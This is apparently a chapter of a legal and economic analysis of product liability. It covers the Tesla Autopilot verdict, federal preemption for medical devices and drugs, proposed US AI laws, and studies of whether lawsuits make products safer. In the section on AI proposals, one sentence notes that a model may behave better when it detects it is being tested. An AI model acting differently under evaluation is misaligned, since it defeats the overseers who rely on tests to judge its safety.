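Tesla had given many warnings. The owner's manual, which drivers could read on the car's touchscreen, contained several pages of them, including one to use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads. Each time McGee turned Autosteer on, a message reminded him to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over. Tesla (2025) argued after the trial that it had no duty to warn him, because every driver knows it is dangerous to speed through a stop sign while looking for a phone.

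Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom had rejected that framing and asked instead whether it was obvious that a driver could not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The name suggested that the car was more capable than it was, and Tesla's own surveys had found that a significant number of consumers thought it meant the car could drive itself. McGee knew he was responsible for driving, but he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes.

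Bloom found that the messages on the screen were closer to instructions than to warnings, because they did not mention the risk of injury or death. The warnings in the manual seemed clear, but McGee had never read them. His failure to read them would normally have ended the claim, but Bloom let it go to the jury because an expert had testified that the electronic manual was hard to use, so Tesla might have been to blame for McGee not reading it.

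The warning claim still looks like the weaker part of the case. McGee testified that he would probably have expected the car to stop even if he had read the manual. Tesla pointed out that he had not read the printed manuals for his other cars either, and that this car gave him one audible alert and four visual ones in the 75 seconds before the crash.

#### What a different design could have done

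The record makes it doubtful that better warnings would have helped, but it also supports a safer design. Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on using Autopilot. Tesla recorded this behaviour but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. The manual warned against using Autosteer on this kind of road, but the car allowed it.

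The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have limited Autopilot to suitable roads, used a camera to check that the driver was watching, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. Tesla replied that no car on sale in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions, and that braking for objects beside the road would cause new accidents when the system reacted to things that weren't there. Those are good arguments about braking, but they don't explain why Tesla let drivers use Autopilot where its manual told them not to.

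Causation is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and knew the road well. Their own experts accepted that his phone might have distracted him even in a car without Autopilot. The jury had to decide whether he would have looked away from the road for so long if he had not thought the car would keep him safe.

Benavides Leon and Angulo could not have read Tesla's warnings. Florida courts let bystanders sue a maker for failing to warn the user, but that right protects them only if the user would have followed the warning. Bloom dismissed a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation because Tesla had made no statements to the victims and they had not relied on any. Preventing drivers from engaging Autopilot on rural roads would protect bystanders there whether or not the driver reads or believes the warnings.

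#### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It awarded $129 million in compensatory damages, including $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025). Tesla owes 33% of the compensatory damages and all of the punitive damages.

| Award | Full amount | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
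| Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

McGee's share of the compensatory damages is about $86 million, which few drivers could pay. So although Tesla lost the case, blaming the user saved it a large sum at the victims' expense.

The defence would have worked much better against a claim by McGee himself. A driver who was 67% at fault would collect nothing from Tesla in most states, as Marquette University Law School notes, because those states bar claims by people mostly to blame for their own injuries. If only users are hurt, a developer that can persuade juries to blame them may pay very little, however easily it could have improved the design.

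In February 2026, Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports.

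The punitive damages seem the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida generally limits them to three times compensatory damages. Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, which would allow $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that only Tesla's $42.6 million share should count, which would reduce the award to about $128 million. It also cites *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages over another Autopilot crash, partly because Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. So warnings may protect a company from punitive damages even where they do not excuse the design.

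The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that if courts demand a warning for every risk, consumers will ignore all the warnings. That may be true, but a maker that expects people to ignore its warnings has more reason to improve its design.

The other argument is that the verdict punishes Tesla for innovating. Nobody claims that a 2019 car without driver assistance was defective because it lacked a camera to watch the driver, so Tesla might have faced a lower risk of lawsuits if it had never offered Autopilot. This is a fair worry, particularly if driver assistance prevents more crashes than it causes. But Tesla could also have reduced that risk by offering Autopilot only on the roads it was designed for, which would have kept most of the benefit.

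Tesla and the Chamber would leave reasonable design choices to engineers and safety regulators instead of juries. In this case the regulator was slow. In December 2023, after a federal investigation and more than four years after the crash, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on inattentive drivers.

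## How did federal preemption take liability off medical device makers?

The approach that Tesla and the Chamber of Commerce favour already applies, more or less, to the riskiest medical devices. Once the FDA has approved such a device after a full safety review, patients injured by it usually cannot sue the maker, even if they can show that a safer design was available.

Under preemption, federal law displaces state law, including the right to sue under it. Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a state rule would conflict with federal law. Because tort law is mostly state law, preemption can end a claim before any court considers whether the product was dangerous.

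### Two routes to market

Congress set up federal review of medical devices in 1976, after serious infections and several deaths among women who used the contraceptive device Dalkon Shield. The Congressional Research Service describes the two main routes through that review in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*.

Premarket approval is for devices that support life or pose a serious potential risk, such as replacement heart valves. The maker submits its safety studies, manufacturing methods, proposed label and samples. The FDA approves the device only if it has reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. It weighs benefits against risks, so it can approve a device it knows will sometimes fail. In the 1990s each review took the agency about 1,200 hours. After approval, the maker generally has to file a supplement to its application and get permission before making any change that affects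 safety.

The other route is 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The new device must have the same intended use, and if its technology differs, the maker must show that the difference raises no new safety questions. In the 1990s, a 510(k) review took the FDA about 20 hours.

### Lohr and Riegel

The 1976 law bars states from imposing "any requirement" on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It does not mention lawsuits. The Supreme Court decided how the clause applies to them in two cases against Medtronic, one of the largest device makers.

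Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process, comparing it with an older device without requiring any particular design. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her suit continue, but five of the nine justices thought a jury's verdict could count as a state requirement.

That view decided *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a balloon catheter to 10 atmospheres in a heavily calcified artery, although the label gave a limit of eight and warned against using the catheter in such arteries. It burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The catheter had premarket approval, and the Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one. It reasoned in two steps:

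1. Premarket approval imposes federal requirements, because the maker must build the device almost exactly as the FDA approved it.
2. A state's negligence and strict liability rules are requirements too, and they are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones if they would make the maker do something more.

Medtronic might have won at trial anyway, because the doctor had ignored the label, but the rule also protects makers whose own design is at fault. Suppose the FDA had given the clinic's booking agent premarket approval without the $5,000 emergency check. If a patient sued the maker for leaving out the check, she would be asking a jury to require a different design from the one the FDA approved, so *Riegel* would block her claim. She could sue only the clinic, as the agent's user, and only if it had used the agent carelessly.

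Supporters of the ruling argue that FDA scientists consider everyone a device might help, while a jury sees one injured person. That difference is real, but a jury hearing a design claim usually also has to consider whether a reasonable alternative existed. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted in dissent that makers of new drugs can still be sued, even though those drugs go through a review at least as rigorous as the one for devices. She also doubted that Congress would have taken away patients' claims without creating another source of compensation.

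The FDA had argued in the 1990s that approval did not preempt these suits, because even thorough regulation could miss problems. It reversed its position in the early 2000s, describing approval as setting maximum as well as minimum requirements. After *Riegel*, members of Congress introduced bills to restore the right to sue, but none became law.

### The narrow gap

Patients can still sue if the maker broke the FDA's rules, because a state that awards damages for breaking a federal rule adds no new requirement. Lawyers call these suits parallel claims, and an earlier case, *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), makes them hard to bring.

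In *Buckman*, patients injured by bone screws sued a consultant who had allegedly helped the maker get clearance by deceiving the FDA about the screws' intended use. The Supreme Court held that only the federal government may punish fraud on the FDA. It worried that such suits would lead applicants to overload the agency with documents for fear of leaving something out.

Together, the two rulings leave what a federal appeals court called a "narrow gap". The patient must sue over conduct that violates federal law, but that conduct must also be wrongful under state law for some reason other than the federal violation. Suppose the FDA approved a heart wire with welds of a certain strength:

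- If the maker produced a batch with weaker welds, a patient whose wire broke can sue for negligent manufacturing.
- If the welds met the specification but the specification was too weak, she cannot sue.
- If her only complaint is that the maker lied to the FDA about the welds, she cannot sue either.

So liability gives the maker a reason to follow the approved design but little reason to improve it.

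A patient may also struggle to find out whether the maker broke the rules, because the approved specifications are largely confidential. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, eased this problem somewhat in *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010). Margaret Bausch had received an artificial hip six days after the FDA told its maker that the manufacturing process violated federal standards. The court let her suit continue without identifying the exact defect or rule, because she could not see the relevant documents until discovery.

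A pump that delivered painkillers to Richard Stengel's spine left him paralysed. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), he alleged that, after the pump was approved, Medtronic knew of the danger but did not report it to the FDA as federal law required. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed the claim because it found that Arizona law could require Medtronic to warn the agency. But the Arizona Supreme Court held in 2018 that state law imposes no such duty. Whether a maker owes damages for hiding failures from the regulator may therefore depend on the state.

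### Sprint Fidelis

The clearest example of *Riegel*'s effect is Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire (called a lead) that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart. The defibrillator detects a dangerous rhythm and sends a shock through the lead to correct it. If the lead cracks, the patient may receive shocks she doesn't need or miss one that would have saved her.

The FDA approved Sprint Fidelis in June 2004 as a supplement to an application it had first approved in the 1990s. The new lead was about a quarter thinner than Medtronic's previous model. Patients who later sued alleged that Medtronic had not tested the lead adequately and had used a welding method prone to damaging it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota described their allegations in *In re Medtronic, Inc. Sprint Fidelis Leads Products Liability Litigation* (2009) and had to accept them as true at that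 stage of the case.

In 2006 patients began to suffer painful, unnecessary shocks, and a doctor at the Minneapolis Heart Institute traced them to fractured leads. In May 2007 Medtronic asked the FDA to approve changes to the lead's design and manufacturing, allegedly saying only that the changes would make it more "robust". The FDA approved them in July, but hospitals kept receiving and implanting the old version. In September Medtronic filed more than 120 failure reports, which the patients said were overdue. It recalled the leads on October 15, when about 257,000 were implanted in patients.

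Removing a lead can be dangerous because scar tissue grows around it. Medtronic advised most patients to leave theirs in place. Of the 13 deaths known by 2010, four followed surgery to take the lead out, according to the Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010). One patient, Liz Fossum, received 54 shocks.

#### The dismissal

Patients brought about 1,200 cases in federal court, according to MPR News' *Judge dismisses suits against Medtronic* (2009). Judge Richard Kyle dismissed them all in January 2009, less than a year after *Riegel*.

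The patients argued that Medtronic should have stopped selling the old lead once it had approval for a better one. Kyle ruled that no federal rule required this, so a state could not require it either. The patients' complaint about late reports to the FDA failed because, under *Buckman*, only the government could enforce the reporting rules. Their manufacturing claim failed because they challenged the welding method the FDA had approved, rather than alleging that Medtronic had departed from it. Kyle expressed sympathy but wrote that the court "simply cannot provide a remedy". Insurers that had paid for patients' treatment also lost.

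If the allegations were true, Medtronic had an approved, safer design in July 2007 but kept supplying the older one for about three months without becoming liable for the injuries. A threat of damages would have been most useful in that situation, because the maker knew of the danger and had a remedy ready. No court heard the evidence, so Medtronic's account was never tested.

The Eighth Circuit upheld the dismissal in October 2010. According to an article by the law firm that represented Medtronic (Mondaq, 2010), the court added that a state could not require the company to give more warnings even if federal law had allowed it to. One judge would have let the patients pursue limited discovery on the manufacturing claim.

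#### Who paid

The patients did receive some money, because the day before that ruling Medtronic (2010) announced a $268 million settlement without admitting liability. Appeals were still pending in federal and state courts, so Medtronic was paying to remove the risk of losing one. The settlement covered about 8,100 people, according to Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits*. That averages about $33,000 each, before lawyers' fees and the patients' repayments to Medicare, Medicaid and private insurers. The settlement was less than 2% of Medtronic's revenue for the previous year.

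Public insurance bore much of the rest. In *Cardiac Device Recalls*, Knight (2012) cites an estimate he co-wrote, which put the cost to Medicare of monitoring and replacing the leads at $287 million over five years. The estimate assumed that 1.8% of leads would fail each year, or about 9% over the period. Canadian doctors later found a failure rate of about 17% at five years, so the true cost was probably higher. Knight asks whether it might reach $3 billion, but roughly doubling the failure rate would not multiply the cost by ten.

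Seven recalled or prematurely failed heart devices cost Medicare $1.5 billion from 2005 to 2014, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Comply With Medicare Requirements for Reporting Certain Cardiac Device*. Patients paid another $140 million as their share of the bills, MPR News reports in *Medicare paid $1.5 billion over defective cardiac devices* (2017).

Knight also describes the recall of an artificial hip made by DePuy. The company offered to cover patients' medical costs and lost wages, though Knight's father had received nothing after six months. In 2013 it agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle roughly 8,000 claims, or about $300,000 each. Injuries explain part of the difference in payments, since everyone in the DePuy settlement had needed a second operation and some Sprint Fidelis patients had not. But DePuy also had no defence under *Riegel*,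 because its hip had reached the market through 510(k) clearance.

#### How much review the leads received

The usual justification for protecting makers of approved devices, that the FDA has already examined the devices thoroughly, is less convincing for those approved as supplements to earlier approvals. A study by Benjamin Rome and colleagues, described in Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology's *Some Cardiac Devices Approved Without Updated Clinical Data* (2014), found that 77 original approvals for pacemakers and similar devices had led to 5,829 supplements by 2012. About 37% of these changed the design or materials at least slightly. In one class of supplement from 2010 to 2012, only 23% included new clinical data.

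Supplements let patients benefit from small improvements without years of delay, and the study did not find that the FDA was neglecting its job. But a maker gets the same legal protection for the fiftieth version of a device as for the first, even if nobody has tested the new version in patients.

### Why drug makers are easier to sue

The 1976 preemption clause covers medical devices, and Congress never passed an equivalent for prescription drugs. To block a state-law claim, a drug maker therefore has to show implied preemption, usually by proving that it could not have obeyed both state and federal law.

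Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected Wyeth's anti-nausea drug in a risky way. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of its label barred her lawsuit. The Supreme Court ruled for Levine because FDA rules let the maker of a brand-name drug strengthen its warning first and seek approval afterwards, so Wyeth could have obeyed both federal and state law.

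Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, must copy the brand-name label, so the Court held in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) that patients could not sue them for inadequate warnings. *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013) extended this to design claims, because a generic maker cannot change the drug's ingredients either. Karen Bartlett, who had suffered severe burn-like injuries from a generic painkiller, lost a $21 million award. The Court rejected the argument that the company could have obeyed both federal and state law by not selling the drug. A patient's right to sue can therefore depend on whether the pharmacist gave her the brand-name pill or the generic, which makes little sense as a way to deter harm.

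*Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) clarified when federal law preempts a failure-to-warn claim against a brand-name drug maker. The maker must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for a warning and that the FDA told it the agency would not approve one. A judge, not a jury, decides whether it has. A device maker with premarket approval does not have to show that the FDA knew about the risk that injured the patient or made a decision on it.

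### Monsanto v. Durnell

In June 2026 the Supreme Court applied *Riegel* outside medicine. John Durnell developed a cancer of the immune system after using the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which approves pesticide labels, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient was unlikely to cause cancer.

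In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and a maker must use the EPA-approved label. The majority called *Riegel* "dispositive" and noted that several other federal statutes contain similar clauses.

Durnell objected that new evidence might appear after the EPA approved a label. The majority answered that makers must report new evidence of harm, and that the EPA can demand changes and must review each pesticide every 15 years. That answer relies heavily on makers reporting promptly, which the Sprint Fidelis patients said Medtronic had failed to do. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the real federal requirement was the statute's general ban on misleading or inadequate labels, according to Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS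 Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*. On that reading, Missouri's duty to warn would have added nothing to the federal requirement.

The pesticide clause is narrower than the device clause because it covers only labelling and packaging. In 2005 the Court held that it does not block claims over a pesticide's design. A federal AI law with a clause limited to disclosures might also allow design claims, but a clause that barred "any requirement" might block them.

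### Can patients sue the makers of AI medical devices?

The FDA has authorised well over 1,000 devices that use AI, more than nine in ten of them through 510(k) clearance. Under *Lohr*, a patient can generally sue the maker of a cleared device over its design or warnings. For example, if software for reading brain scans missed a patient's bleed, she could argue that a reasonable alternative design would have caught it. Premarket approval would normally block that claim, but only a handful of AI devices have it.

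Some new kinds of AI have no earlier device to compare with. If the risk is low or moderate, the maker can use a third route, called De Novo, as the maker of the eye-disease system IDx-DR did. The FDA then sets special controls for that type of device, such as particular tests or label contents, and a maker could argue that these are specific federal requirements. In 1997 a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument about tampons and blocked a warning claim, because the FDA had already prescribed the label's wording on toxic shock. The defence would probably cover only what the controls address.

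Much medical AI is not legally a device. Federal law exempts software that only schedules appointments, and some software that gives doctors advice they can check themselves. The clinic's agent might lose that exemption because it also sorts patients by urgency. But if the FDA has never reviewed the agent, its developer has no approval to rely on in court.

### What AI developers would owe in return

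Device makers gave up the freedom to sell and change their products as they liked, and received protection from most lawsuits. Several federal proposals from 2026 would override state AI laws, but they differ widely in what they would require of developers. The exact wording of each proposal matters after *Riegel* and *Durnell*, because a ban on state "requirements" can end lawsuits even if it doesn't mention lawsuits.

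The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. It would preserve common-law remedies, including product liability claims, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire a licensed outside body to check their compliance twice a year. They would also have to report safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger was imminent, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*.

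Under this draft, developers would need regular checks but not prior approval, and the patient with chest pain could still sue. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His concern is fair for new state statutes, but less so for lawsuits. However, a clause preserving lawsuits doesn't fully guarantee them. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a car should have had an airbag, even though the federal law had such a clause, because regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between safety systems.

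Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft bill from March, would expand liability. Developers would face federal claims for negligence and strict liability, including for financial and psychological harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026). A developer and a deployer that both contributed to a harm would be jointly and severally liable. A deployer that substantially modified a system would count as its developer. The draft would preserve state common law. Developers that refused federal evaluation of their most advanced systems could be fined at least $1 million a day.

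A third proposal is closer to premarket approval. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models. The bill would also override state AI laws, but its text had not been published in mid-September, according to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

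| System or proposal | What makers or developers would owe | Effect on injury suits |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval for devices | Full FDA review before sale | Blocks most |
| White House framework, March 2026 | No minimum safeguards in return for the shield | Could block many that involve misuse by others |
| Great American AI Act | Risk plans, incident reports and outside checks | Preserves them |
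| Trump America AI Act | A duty of care and federal evaluations | Adds federal claims |
| Senate negotiations | Design against catastrophic risks; possible block on release | Unknown |

In return for its immunity, the RISE Act demands published documents but no outside review.

Even if Congress required prior approval, the case for immunity would be weaker for a general-purpose model than for a heart lead. The FDA reviews a lead for one use, while a model has thousands of uses, changes often, and may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator could reasonably approve a model for release without considering how it responds to a patient with chest pain.

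If negotiators want to protect developers from conflicting orders, *Albrecht* is a better model than *Riegel*. A developer would escape liability for a particular danger only if it had told the regulator everything it knew and the regulator had refused to allow the safeguard in question. Developers would then have a reason to disclose what they know, and would still be liable for dangers the regulator had never considered.

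## Are products safer when their makers can be sued?

Protection from lawsuits, such as *Riegel* gave device makers, could make products more dangerous, because makers would have less reason to improve them. But it could also reduce accidents, if users who can no longer sue become more careful or if makers bring out safer products sooner. Economists have tried to measure these effects, mostly in medical devices and private aviation.

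### Approved and cleared devices

Medical devices may have killed up to 83,000 people and caused up to 1.7 million injuries over a recent ten-year period, according to Horvath's *Medical Device Dangers*. The most direct test of *Riegel*'s effect on safety would compare how injuries per patient changed after 2008 for approved devices, which gained a shield from lawsuits, and for cleared devices, which did not.

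That comparison is difficult. The FDA's injury reports do not show how many patients used a device, so a rise in reports may mean only that more people have one. Approved devices also tend to treat more serious conditions than cleared ones. Most devices in use in 2009 were designed before the ruling, so any effect on design would have taken years to appear. The studies below measure things that are easier to observe.

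*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) found that after *Riegel*, approvals rose in high-risk product categories relative to low-risk ones, so makers seem to have responded to the protection from lawsuits. Doctors also changed how they used devices, which fits the idea that the ruling moved liability from makers to doctors. But approvals are a poor measure of safety. Some of the extra devices may have been valuable treatments that the fear of lawsuits had kept off the market, and others may not have been worth the risk.

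*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) counts the mass lawsuits that each of 45 leading device companies faced in federal court from 1995 to 2020, and the new products each submitted to the FDA. After *Riegel*, a company's yearly chance of facing a mass lawsuit over a given category of approved device fell by about three percentage points, compared with high-risk cleared devices.

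The remaining lawsuits also seem to have had less influence on what companies built. Before 2008, a company fighting a mass lawsuit in an approved-device category was 12 percentage points less likely to submit a new product in that category that year. After 2008, that effect disappeared. Galasso and Luo suggest that the remaining lawsuits were less often about design, since *Riegel* blocks most design claims. If so, the ruling removed the lawsuits most likely to influence how devices are made, though this does not show that designs got worse.

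### How makers respond to lawsuits

The same study has more direct evidence on safety. Galasso and Luo compared devices that a company introduced before, during and after a mass lawsuit in the same category. The share of problem reports that involved injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during the lawsuit than for earlier devices, and 47 points lower for those introduced afterwards.

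Companies also did more safety research while they were being sued. About 6.6% of the patents in the study concerned safety, and this share rose by 1.7 percentage points during litigation, then returned to its earlier level.

These results suggest, but don't prove, that lawsuits lead to safer devices. Galasso and Luo had no figures on how many patients used each device, and doctors may have stopped using devices from a troubled category on their sickest patients. Lawsuits also tend to follow unusually dangerous products, so the next product might have been safer even if nobody had sued.

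The lawsuits also slowed the introduction of new products. They lasted about seven years on average. While one was under way, the company was about 40% less likely to introduce a new device in that category in any given year. Its rivals slowed down too, but by less. New product introductions recovered after the litigation ended, and the company did not slow down in its other categories or in its overall patenting.

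Part of the delay may come from the rules of evidence. A company that redesigns its product during a lawsuit may help the plaintiffs argue that the old design was defective. This might be less of a problem for AI, because a developer can change a hosted model without launching a new product. For example, OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT soon after Adam Raine's family sued.

Lawsuits may delay products even if the prospect of liability encourages research. Galasso and Luo cite a study of large US firms in the 1980s, which found that firms with higher liability insurance premiums spent more on research. This is only a correlation, and firms that do a lot of research may simply sell riskier products. They also cite an experiment in which judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If courts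 treat AI the same way, a system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces could still be a legal risk for its developer.

Lawsuits also depend on what the public can find out. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let some device makers send summaries of problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made litigation more likely, but hidden ones did not. A right to sue AI developers may therefore do less for safety if developers keep their incident records private.

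### Devices that lost their protection

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device makers that became easier to sue, the reverse of what happened in *Riegel*. The FDA sometimes decides that a type of device, such as ventilator tubing, no longer needs review before sale. In the 1990s many makers of reviewed devices could cite their FDA clearance as a defence in court. When the FDA dropped the review, they lost that defence.

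Rogers used FDA records, patents and insurance claims to compare the affected devices with similar ones whose rules had not changed. Serious injuries and other severe events fell significantly after the change, even though the government was checking less. The result held in a subset of devices for which Rogers could account for the number of patients using them.

Two details suggest that liability was partly responsible. First, the improvement was concentrated among larger companies. By Shavell's reasoning, small companies should respond less to liability because they can escape large awards through bankruptcy. Second, Rogers found no detectable change in safety when the FDA deregulated another group of devices after the legal defence had gone.

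Competition might also have improved the products, because the end of review raised the number of new entrants by 72%, though that would not easily explain why the gains were mainly at larger firms. The devices were also simple and familiar. Rogers argues that removing review too early, while makers are still discovering how a product fails, can increase risk. General-purpose AI models seem much closer to that stage than ventilator tubing does, so the study is better evidence that liability affects makers than that it could replace testing for AI.

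### The pilots of older planes

Shielding makers from lawsuits can also affect users. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which protects the makers of small aircraft from most accident claims once a plane is 18 years old. Before then, makers had been sued over planes sold decades earlier.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year cut-off to estimate that the liability shield reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%. Tabarrok explains in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the study can isolate the response of owners and pilots because the manufacturers had built these planes long before and no longer controlled them.

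Owners retired older planes, and pilots flew less at night and took more precautions, such as filing flight plans. Most of the reduction in accidents seems to have come from modest changes in how much people flew and in what conditions. People take less care when someone else will cover part of the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard.

This is the strongest evidence that users change their behavior when the law shields makers from liability. It supports Hay and Spier's argument that holding only the maker liable gives users too little reason to be careful. But it supports shielding AI developers less strongly, for two reasons.

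First, the makers could not redesign planes that were already 18 years old, so shielding them from lawsuits prevented few safety improvements. But a developer that hosts its model can improve it for every customer at any time. The emergency check for the clinic's agent would cut the yearly chance of harm from 2% to 0.5%. If shielding the developer made the clinic 13.6% safer but meant that nobody added the check, the chance would fall only to about 1.7%.

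Second, pilots had their own lives at stake, whereas when the clinic's agent misses a heart attack, it is the patient who is injured. The clinic's staff have a financial reason to be more careful only if the clinic is liable. The 1994 Act also kept makers liable to people not on board, such as someone hit on the ground, so the study offers little evidence about what happens to third parties when makers are shielded from their claims.

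Liability may also have made flying more dangerous by making new planes more expensive. In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) report that the industry's liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They estimate that this cut sales of new small aircraft by 90%, so people kept flying older planes. The ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also increased sales of homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

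The estimate depends on how much of the collapse in sales was due to liability, which is hard to separate from everything else that affected the industry in those years. Still, if liability made hosted AI models much more expensive, some users might similarly switch to free models with weaker safeguards.

### Suppliers of implant materials

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients with faulty jaw implants sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont had not designed the implants, but the company that made them had gone bankrupt. Other large suppliers saw that they could be sued too and stopped selling materials to makers of permanent implants.

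Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared implants with other medical technologies before and after this rise in suppliers' risk. Innovation in implants fell sharply, while the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. So liability on one company in the supply chain mainly reduced innovation at the companies that bought from it.

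The main reason, according to Galasso and Luo, was that suppliers faced liability out of proportion to what they earned from implants. Suppose a chemical company makes $50,000 a year selling polymer to implant makers and faces $1 million a year in legal costs. It will leave that market even if it expects to win every case.

In 1998 Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which generally protects suppliers of implant materials and parts from liability, unless they also made or sold the implant or what they supplied did not meet the agreed specifications.

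The study covers one unusually severe episode and measures innovation, not harm to patients. Some of the implants that nobody developed might have been dangerous. But patients also lose if a useful implant never reaches them, and the episode shows this can happen when the law makes a distant supplier pay for harm from someone else's product.

Like DuPont, a model developer sells the same general-purpose product to thousands of businesses and does not design what they build with it. If a startup selling AI legal advice went bankrupt after a costly error, its clients would probably seek compensation from the developer. If legal or medical customers brought in little revenue compared with the risk, the developer might stop serving them.

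The comparison is weaker when the model itself causes the failure. A model's training largely determines whether an agent recognises a heart attack, whereas a polymer does not determine how a jaw implant works. A developer can also monitor a hosted model and change it, but DuPont could not observe the implants in patients' jaws.

So if the clinic's agent cancels the wrong appointment because another company connected it to an outdated calendar, the model's developer is much like DuPont. If the agent tells a patient with chest pain to wait a week, the developer is more like the implant's maker. A developer that gives its model away is in between, because it chose the design but earns nothing from the model's use and cannot control it.

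### Is product liability worth its cost?

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), the economists Polinsky and Shavell question whether product liability is worth having for many products. They argue that its benefits are often smaller than they look. A company whose product hurts people may lose sales, and a regulator may force it to fix the problem. Liability makes products safer only to the extent that it adds to these pressures. Most Americans also have health insurance, which covers part of their losses if they are injured.

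The costs, by contrast, are large. On average, for every dollar that victims receive through product liability, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Makers pass their share on in higher prices, which can discourage people from buying useful products.

Polinsky and Shavell support this argument with studies of industries in which lawsuits multiplied during the 1970s and 1980s:

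| Product | Growth in liability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Makers' costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Studied over 1950–1988 | No detectable reduction in deaths |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | Suits against makers rose from 2 a year in 1978–1980 to 217 a year in 1985–1987 | Vaccine essentially unchanged |

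The research on cars also included five case studies, one on the Ford Pinto's fuel tanks. After several explosions became widely known, Ford changed the design because of bad publicity and pressure from the regulator. Liability was not necessary for a safety improvement in any of the five cases, although in some it was sufficient or made the improvement happen sooner. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that lawsuits can also create some of the publicity that puts market pressure on manufacturers.

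These studies are not strong evidence that liability has no effect. They mostly follow trends in one industry without a comparison group, while regulation and technology were also changing. They also compare different levels of liability rather than liability with none. Makers could already be sued for negligence before the number of lawsuits rose, so the most valuable precautions may already have been in place. The vaccine figures do not show whether manufacturers could have made a safer vaccine.

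Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, call the evidence "surprisingly scant". They object mainly that Polinsky and Shavell want to abandon a whole body of law because nobody has proved that it works, a test few other areas of law would pass. They also think Polinsky and Shavell trust markets and regulators too much.

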